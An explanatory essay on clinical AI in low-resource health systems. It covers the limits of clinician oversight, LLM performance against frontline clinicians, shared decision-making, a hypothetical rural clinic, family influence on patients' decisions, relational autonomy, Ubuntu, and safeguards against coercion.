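In a June 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that having a clinician in the loop works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection, in rich and poor countries alike. They point to the combination of time pressure and automation bias, and they also argue that AI can amplify existing inequities far more widely than any one clinician could. Pakenham-Walsh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, recommended the Viewpoint to a global network of health workers as a "compelling case".

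They also argue that a single reviewer can't detect harms that fall on people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a tool is wrong for 15% of older women and younger men but only 5% of younger women and older men, and the four groups are equal in size. Its error rate is then 10% for men, women, older people and younger people. A report that broke down errors by sex and by age separately would show no disparity, and a clinician who sees a few older women each week would be unlikely to notice the pattern.

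Abulibdeh and colleagues call oversight that depends on continuous human availability "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" where clinicians have very large patient loads. Such oversight could increase risk if, for example, a supplier tests its product less thoroughly because it expects clinicians to catch the errors.

"Symbolic" is too strong a word for review in some settings. Penda's officers often departed from the software's red alerts without good reason, which shows that clinicians can have a real say in decisions and still review the software's advice poorly. But the Viewpoint is convincing about what an individual can't see. The clinician in the last example would still lack the missing statistics even with more time or courage.

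Abulibdeh and colleagues draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares responsibility for changing it, whether or not they are to blame. They propose three changes:

- Clinicians would treat AI as one voice in a deliberation, an approach they call co-reasoning. Salloch and Eriksen use the same term for reasoning with patients.
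- Communities would own the governance of these systems and have the authority to suspend harmful ones.
- Liability would move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

Co-reasoning takes time, which these clinics lack, so it could realistically apply only to difficult cases. Unlike state certification, community governance would let the people who live with a tool's mistakes stop it without waiting for a ministry. They would need data on patient outcomes, and help interpreting it from someone independent of the supplier. They would also have to consider who loses care while the tool is off. In the hypothetical clinic, suspending it for a week would leave up to 170 people without a correct diagnosis.

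Institutional liability is the most practical of the three for an overstretched nurse, provided that the right institution is held liable. If the law makes only the deploying organisation liable, a district clinic may have to pay even though it had no more control over the design than she did. Patients would need a way to claim against a foreign developer, perhaps through an insurance fund that suppliers must pay into before they can sell.

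### What happens when frontline workers use AI?

Language models can give very good answers to the questions that come up in these clinics. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) compared several models with local clinicians on 11 measures, each scored out of five. GPT-4o averaged 4.48, and Gemini-2 averaged 4.49 and scored an average of 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, but still scored higher than the clinicians. Each model response cost less than one five-hundredth as much as a clinician's.

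Stronger models have come out since, so a lack of medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the comparison scored only answers, and a frontline worker still has to ask the right question, examine the patient and have the treatment available. In Pakistan, wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI, and in Kenya better notes did not clearly lead to better recovery. Okumu (2026) warns against celebrating the earlier Penda results too soon in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*.

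Penda's clinics are also a favourable setting, because their officers are trained and, in the first study, received individual coaching. The Kenyan results can't show how a community health worker with a few weeks' training, a shared phone and an unreliable signal would fare. A tool might help her more, because she has more to learn from it, or harm more of her patients, because she is less able to recognise a bad answer.

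### Can a short consultation be shared?

A shortage of doctors limits how many of the software's outputs anyone can check. It is a much weaker reason to leave patients out of decisions. They are already at the appointment and know things about their own lives that no specialist could supply, so the obstacle to involving them is a lack of time.

Suppose a nurse sees 60 patients in eight hours, or one every eight minutes. If discussing the options properly adds four minutes to each visit, she can see only 40, and 20 people go home untreated. But many visits involve no real choice. Someone with a deep cut needs it cleaned and closed. If 15 of the 60 patients have a decision that depends on their priorities, such as which contraceptive to use or whether to travel to a hospital, the extra discussion takes an hour, and she sees seven or eight fewer people. Software that saved one minute of note-taking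 per patient would make up for that hour if the clinic kept the saved time for these conversations.

The conversation can also be shorter than the one with the stroke patient. The nurse needs to say that there is a choice, ask what would make each option hard to live with, and check that the patient could carry out the plan. It makes little sense to spend two minutes on a treatment the patient can't afford, beyond saying that it exists.

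There is very little evidence on how well this works in poor countries. The trials with knee patients took place in Texas, with much longer consultations, and the outcomes measured at Penda don't show whether patients had a say. The nearest evidence is about fitting care to people's lives. Mussie and colleagues interviewed frontline workers who treat drug-resistant tuberculosis in Ethiopia. The workers described "family-like" relationships with patients and said they adapted treatment protocols to patients' circumstances. These are the workers' own accounts, and some patients may have felt less consulted. In other research, Mussie found that relatives' views could outweigh those of both patient and clinician, which makes it harder to know whose decision a nurse has recorded.

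Nurses and community health workers could plausibly lead much of the process. Asking patients about their goals depends more on patience and a shared language than on a medical degree, and a worker who visits homes may already know which patients have a refrigerator and which can't leave small children overnight. Explaining the options requires accurate figures, which a decision aid or a well-tested program could supply. The most common obstacle for a junior worker is a lack of authority. If her protocol allows only one drug, she can't offer the patient a real choice between two. A health service that wants her to lead shared decisions has to let her act on what the patient chooses.

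A community health worker may also be the patient's neighbour. That can build trust, but a woman who wants contraception without her in-laws knowing may prefer to speak to a stranger, or even to a machine.

### One nurse, one tool and a weekly call

A hypothetical rural clinic, five hours from the hospital, has one nurse, who sees about 200 people a week. She enters symptoms and measurements into a diagnostic tool, which lists likely conditions and its confidence in each. A specialist phones for an hour every Thursday, which is enough time for ten cases at six minutes each.

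On Monday, a mother brings in a two-year-old who is breathing fast. The tool rates pneumonia as unlikely, but the nurse thinks the child looks ill. Waiting until Thursday for the specialist could be fatal, so the nurse follows a rule the two of them agreed in advance: treat if she suspects pneumonia or the tool flags it, and send the child to hospital at any sign of danger. Under this rule, some children will get antibiotics they don't need, which has harms including drug resistance. The nurse and specialist accept this because missing a case of pneumonia is far worse.

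A man has had a cough for three weeks, and the tool rates tuberculosis as unlikely. He mentions that his trousers no longer stay up, which suggests he has lost weight. The tool's questions didn't cover weight loss, so the nurse adds it and runs the tool again. She sends a sputum sample whatever the new result is, because the test is cheap and untreated tuberculosis could spread to his family. She also reports the missing question to the supplier. If other clinics have reported it too, the fault is in the tool, and the ministry should have it corrected everywhere.

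On Wednesday, the tool recommends insulin for a woman whose diabetes tablets no longer control her blood sugar. She feels well, so the decision can wait a day. The nurse asks what worries her. She sells vegetables at a market, has no refrigerator, and once saw a cousin collapse after an injection. None of that is in the tool's data. On Thursday the woman joins the call, and the specialist explains that insulin would lower her blood sugar more reliably but could drop it too far if she skipped a meal. Another tablet would be less likely to do that but might not be enough. She chooses to try the tablet for three months and come back sooner if she is constantly thirsty. The specialist considers that safe, so it is her decision.

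If she later needs insulin, software could reduce the time she needs from the specialist. Gupta describes UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025 to give insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the system can withhold advice or tell the patient to seek help. The specialist could set those limits on a Thursday and leave dose adjustments to the software until the next call. The limits should be narrower than in an American city, because severe low blood sugar is more dangerous when help is five hours away.

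Of the ten cases the specialist hears about each week, eight could be those in which the nurse disagreed with the tool, the tool reported low confidence, or the treatment would be hard to reverse. The other two should be picked at random from the cases in which the nurse agreed with the tool, because otherwise nobody would discover the mistakes they shared. Two a week comes to about 100 a year, too few to measure a rare error at one clinic. Thirty clinics that pooled their results would have about 3,000, enough for a ministry to see whether the tool was failing a particular group of patients and, if so, to suspend it for them. The nurse would then go back to her paper protocol for those patients, which she can do safely only if she has kept using it on days when the tool was working.

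## What does shared decision-making require where families take part in the decision?

The market trader with diabetes chose tablets over insulin after talking to a nurse and a specialist. In many clinics, a son or sister would have been there too, perhaps paying for the medicine. Most accounts of shared decision-making include only a clinician and a patient, so they poorly describe visits where a relative's views may decide the treatment.

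Mussie, Kaba and colleagues (2024), in *I Do Not Believe We Should Disclose Everything to an Older Patient*, interviewed 20 patients aged 60 or over and 26 health professionals in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. They found that families could outweigh both the clinician and a patient who was able to decide. One professional described a woman who refused an amputation but had the operation after her relatives kept insisting until she was confused and tired of resisting. Other patients gave way more willingly. One had come to the hospital that day only because her daughter begged her to. Another laughed about accepting the "order" of a younger son, who paid for the medicine.

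Relatives had this influence largely because they contributed so much money and time, and some left their jobs to care for a parent. *Moral challenges and understanding of clinical ethics in Tanzanian hospitals* describes a similar situation, in which relatives usually pay for treatment and staff find it hard to keep the patient's condition from them.

Some families and staff also kept information from patients. One professional agreed with a family not to tell an 80-year-old man that he had COVID-19. Another covered a bag of blood and told the patient it was glucose. Yet most of the older patients who commented on this complained that they heard too little about their treatment.

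The study's bluntest statement, that "the family ultimately decides", came from the only professional who was not Ethiopian. No patient reported feeling forced into a treatment. The interviews show that families sometimes override patients, but they can't show how often.

Software could make it harder to notice when a relative's goals replace the patient's. If a program prompts the user for what matters most to the patient and her son types the answer, a value-flexible system will rank the treatments by his goals and present the result as her preference.

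### Relational autonomy

Relational autonomy is the view that people direct their lives through their relationships. A clinician who asks the relatives to leave is assuming that people decide most freely when they decide alone, which this view rejects. *Beyond individualism* (Dove, Kelly and colleagues, 2017) traces relational autonomy to feminist and communitarian philosophers. The view also draws on the ethics of care, which puts people's dependence on one another at the centre of morality, and African philosophers have developed related ideas.

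The view has two versions. On the causal version, relationships help or hinder a person's decisions from outside. For example, a daughter can help her father decide by explaining his diagnosis, or hinder him by hiding it. On the constitutive version, relationships are part of who the person is. One Ethiopian patient agreed to go to hospital so as not to hurt the children's feelings. On this version, that concern was one of the patient's own reasons, so a private conversation would not have removed it.

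Neither version excuses what happened to the woman who had the amputation. By the professional's account, her relatives wore her down. They could instead have given her a reason to accept the amputation, such as how badly they would miss her, and if she had found that convincing, the decision would have been hers.

People can also misuse relational autonomy to defeat a patient's choice, for example by overruling a pregnant woman for the sake of her future child. Dove and colleagues cite this warning from the legal scholar McLean, and therefore want clinicians to help patients consider the people they care about but leave the final decision to the person most affected.

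### Ubuntu and its critics

Ubuntu literally means "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa. People often explain it with the maxim "a person is a person through other persons". In *Ubuntu as a moral theory and human rights in South Africa*, the philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2011) reads this as moral advice to become more fully human by relating well to others. Relating well combines what Metz calls identity and solidarity. People show identity when they think of themselves as "we" and work towards shared goals. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for the other person's sake.

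Identity and solidarity can exist without each other. Metz suggests that workers and managers may identify with the same firm without caring about each other, while an anonymous helper shows solidarity without identity. Relatives may likewise feel united but want an operation mainly for their own peace of mind. Identity and solidarity together are friendship in a broad sense, and Metz thinks actions are right when they respect relationships of this kind.

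Metz argued in *An African Theory of Bioethics* (2010) that such a theory requires the patient's informed consent, because friends come together of their own accord. Coercing or deceiving a patient is unfriendly even when the aim is to help. But the theory gives less weight to confidentiality, since relatives have a stake in the illness and may help discuss the treatment. On this reading, the COVID patient's family could know his diagnosis but should not have hidden it from him.

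Other philosophers understand the tradition differently or reject it:

- Ifeanyi Menkiti gives priority to the duties that individuals owe to the community.
- Anthony Oyowe argues in *Strange Bedfellows* that individual rights can't rest on a theory whose most basic value is communal harmony.
- Edwin Etieyibo accuses Metz of cultural imperialism for keeping only those African ideas that appeal to an international audience.
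- Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, defends the position that Ubuntu no longer suits modern conditions, either as a way of life or as an ethical theory.

Oyowe's objection matters most in a hospital, where a patient who refuses what everyone else wants may seem to be at fault if harmony comes first. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) responds to a similar concern by saying that his theory requires respect for people's capacity to form friendly relationships, and that this respect can sometimes justify conflict. In reply to Etieyibo, he says that every tradition has gaps and that African ethics should leave behind practices such as unequal education and jobs for women.

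Mussie uses Ubuntu to examine clinical AI but accepts that some versions of it romanticise community and hide inequalities of power. A patient who agrees with her family and one who is afraid to contradict them may both sit quietly while a son speaks. A clinician can't infer from a patient being African whether she agrees or is afraid, and philosophers' disagreements about Ubuntu are another reason not to guess.

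### Does taking part strengthen a patient's moral agency?

Ugar (2025), in *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare*, argues that being left out of decisions costs patients in sub-Saharan Africa more than their individual autonomy. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A human being becomes a person in the full moral sense by forming relationships of identity and solidarity with others.
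2. Doctor and patient form such a relationship when they exchange reasons and values and settle on a treatment together.
3. Doctors who rely too heavily on software's ranking of treatments may stop having this exchange.
4. Overreliance can therefore deprive patients of a chance to exercise their moral agency and take part in their community.
5. Doctors should therefore include patients even when the software is accurate.

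Premise 1 depends on Ubuntu or a similar theory. If people have to earn full personhood by taking part, the premise also risks implying that a patient too ill or withdrawn to do so counts for less. Metz reduces this risk by basing human dignity on the capacity for community, which a withdrawn patient still has. This approach offers less protection to someone who has lost that capacity through advanced dementia.

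Premise 2 is hard to believe for a twelve-minute appointment with a stranger. It is more plausible for long hospital stays, and Ugar points out that an isolated patient may have only the doctor to relate to. Many of the Ethiopian patients had the opposite problem. If relationships build moral agency, these patients' relationships with their children presumably matter at least as much as those with a doctor, but Ugar concentrates on the doctor and patient.

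Premise 3 is a factual claim that doesn't depend on Ubuntu. Ugar anticipates the objection that software only recommends, and replies that tools shape how people see their choices. Studies of automation bias support that reply, but they don't show that doctors talk less with patients. In the Texas trials, knee patients who used an AI aid rated the decision process higher than those who didn't, so a lot depends on how the software is designed.

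Someone who rejects Ubuntu could still accept a more modest argument for including patients. People get better at making decisions by practising, and those who are repeatedly ignored may stop saying what they think. Asking for a patient's reasons also treats her as someone whose reasoning counts, which is what Salloch and Eriksen wanted from co-reasoning. This argument doesn't support Ugar's further claim that the stakes are higher in sub-Saharan Africa.

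### The widow's place in the queue

In Mussie's referral case, software gives an elderly widow low priority based on medical risk, but her clinician knows that her only caregiver may not be free to travel later. The journey also requires her family to negotiate and to spend money they can hardly spare.

Suppose the hospital can take one patient this week and another next month, and the widow is competing with a man who is more seriously ill. Treatment would prevent serious harm in 15 of 100 patients like him and 10 of 100 like her. He can travel at any time. She can travel this week, but has only a one-in-five chance of being able to go next month. If the wait itself does no medical harm, the results for 100 such pairs are:

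| Who goes this week | Harms prevented among the men | Harms prevented among the widows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| The widow | 15 | 10 | 25 |

A ranking based on medical benefit alone puts the man first, but more patients avoid harm if the widow goes first. This would remain true even if waiting harmed the men, as long as it cancelled fewer than eight of the 15 harms prevented among them. Adding a field for the caregiver's availability would therefore correct the ranking.

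The same field could hurt someone else. A second widow has nobody to travel with her in either month, so she has a one-in-five chance of reaching the hospital whenever she is scheduled. A program designed to prevent as much harm as possible would put her last because her place would probably go unused. She needs someone to find her a companion or pay for transport, which would change the facts the program uses. The first widow's caregiver might also be able to stay longer if the clinician phoned the family and explained what was at stake.

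Mussie says that the low ranking leaves the clinician with moral residue. The term usually means something morally important that remains after a justified decision between conflicting values. By that definition, sending the man first in the example would not leave residue, because it would be a mistake that better data could have prevented. Sending the widow first does leave residue, because the man is sicker and still has to wait. The clinician owes him an explanation, and someone should check on him before next month. This obligation exists because the hospital has too few places, so more data would not remove it, and a clinician who drew up the list by hand would have it too.

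### Assessing what software does to relationships

Accuracy tests would not show whether a program had made it harder for the widow's clinician to speak up for her. Mussie proposes examining such effects with a relational impact assessment, which has seven domains and would be used alongside existing checks on safety, privacy and fairness. The last column gives examples of what a clinic could record, some adapted from Mussie's suggestions.

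| Domain | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Does the system strengthen or weaken trust between patients and practitioners? | Share of patients who felt heard, with and without the software |
| Epistemic agency | Can practitioners meaningfully interpret, question and override its advice? | How often they override it, and how often they are right |
| Relational autonomy | Does it support decisions that respect both the patient's preferences and their relationships? | How often the plan matches what the patient said in private |
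| Local knowledge | Do local expertise and context count as legitimate knowledge? | How often a fact added by staff or patients changes the advice |
| Responsibility | Do authority and accountability match? | Share of decisions for which the person answerable could have changed the result |
| Equity and inclusion | Does it burden or exclude some groups more than others? | Errors and referrals by group, including people without a companion |
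| Moral residue | Does it leave ethical burdens behind even when the outcome is technically acceptable? | Staff distress, and follow-up of patients who had to wait |

Some of these figures would be ambiguous. A low override rate may mean that the advice is good or that nurses are afraid to challenge it. A family may trust a clinic more because it agreed to hide a diagnosis from the patient, so the clinic would have to survey patients and relatives separately.

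Mussie doesn't want to turn relationships into a score. Because trust and dependence change over time, Mussie would also repeat the assessment after the software is in use. The proposal is an untested sketch. It isn't known whether two assessors would reach the same conclusions about a clinic, or whether a hospital would act on a bad result.

### Whose wishes count when the family and the patient disagree?

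If the patient is competent, the clinician should follow the patient's wishes. *Patients' preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions* (Alfahmi, 2022) defends this rule for Saudi Arabia, where families often hear a diagnosis before the patient does. Dove and colleagues reach the same conclusion from relational autonomy, and Metz's rejection of coercion, which is based on Ubuntu, also supports it. Because these arguments have different starting points, the rule is harder to dismiss as Western individualism.

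The rule allows families a large part. Alfahmi borrows four ways of deciding from Gómez-Vírseda and colleagues:

- Relatives or clinicians take over without asking the patient.
- The patient asks them to decide.
- Patient and clinician decide together, with relatives if the patient wants them.
- The patient decides alone.

The first two can look identical to an observer, since in both a son may speak while his mother says nothing. The difference is whether she chose the arrangement. A patient may also choose to hear less. Alfahmi cites a British finding that 13% of patients wanted only good news.

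Relatives also have claims of their own. A daughter who would have to leave her job to nurse her father can say what care she can give, and that may rule out a treatment that depends on her. But her claim does not give her the right to impose an operation on him. Her wishes also count for less when he refuses treatment than when he wants treatment she would have to pay for.

Software should treat what relatives can do as facts about which plans are possible, but take the goals from the patient. Suppose a woman scores an amputation 1 out of 5 and four relatives each score it 5. A program that averaged the scores would report 4.2, which would look like strong support and hide her refusal. The program should record who gave each answer. It also shouldn't send her a plain-language explanation that reveals a diagnosis before anyone has asked how much she wants to know.

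If a patient can no longer decide, her relatives may be the best source of evidence about her wishes. The clinician should then ask the relatives what she would have chosen, which may differ from what they want for her.

### Protecting patients from pressure

Alfahmi proposes that clinicians first ask every patient what they want to know and what part, if any, their family should play, then ask again as the illness changes. Under this proposal, clinicians should also look for coercion, especially of women and older people, and discuss any suspicion with the treating team. Social services can help counsel families about the effects of taking over decisions.

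Shared decision-making requires clinicians to ask patients what role they want their family to have, rather than assume it from their culture. Alfahmi describes a case from an American hospital in which a Saudi husband consented to his wife's operation and hid from her that it might affect her fertility. The doctor, who had been trained to accept cultural differences, let him do it.

Asking the patient works best in private, but relatives may refuse to leave. A patient who depends on them may give the answer they expect, and she may face violence at home if she defies them. Living organ donors can face such strong pressure that doctors sometimes invent a medical reason why a reluctant donor can't donate. This lets the donor refuse without losing face, but it means lying to the family. Alfahmi's article argues for the safeguards on ethical grounds but doesn't test whether they reduce coercion.

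A clinician could ask the woman facing amputation, without her relatives present, what she fears and which outcome she could live with. If she agreed, her relatives could then return and explain why they want the operation. If she changed her mind, the clinician could ask her again the next morning, when nobody was pressing her. If she still refused, the clinician would have to tell the family that the operation would not go ahead, even if the software ranked it first.

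A private conversation with the patient can't change who pays for care. Mussie and colleagues suggest that social health insurance might give older Ethiopians more say in their care, because families' authority is justified partly by their financial support. If insurance covered the medicine, the patient who took orders from a younger son might still want the son's advice, but could reject that advice without losing the treatment.
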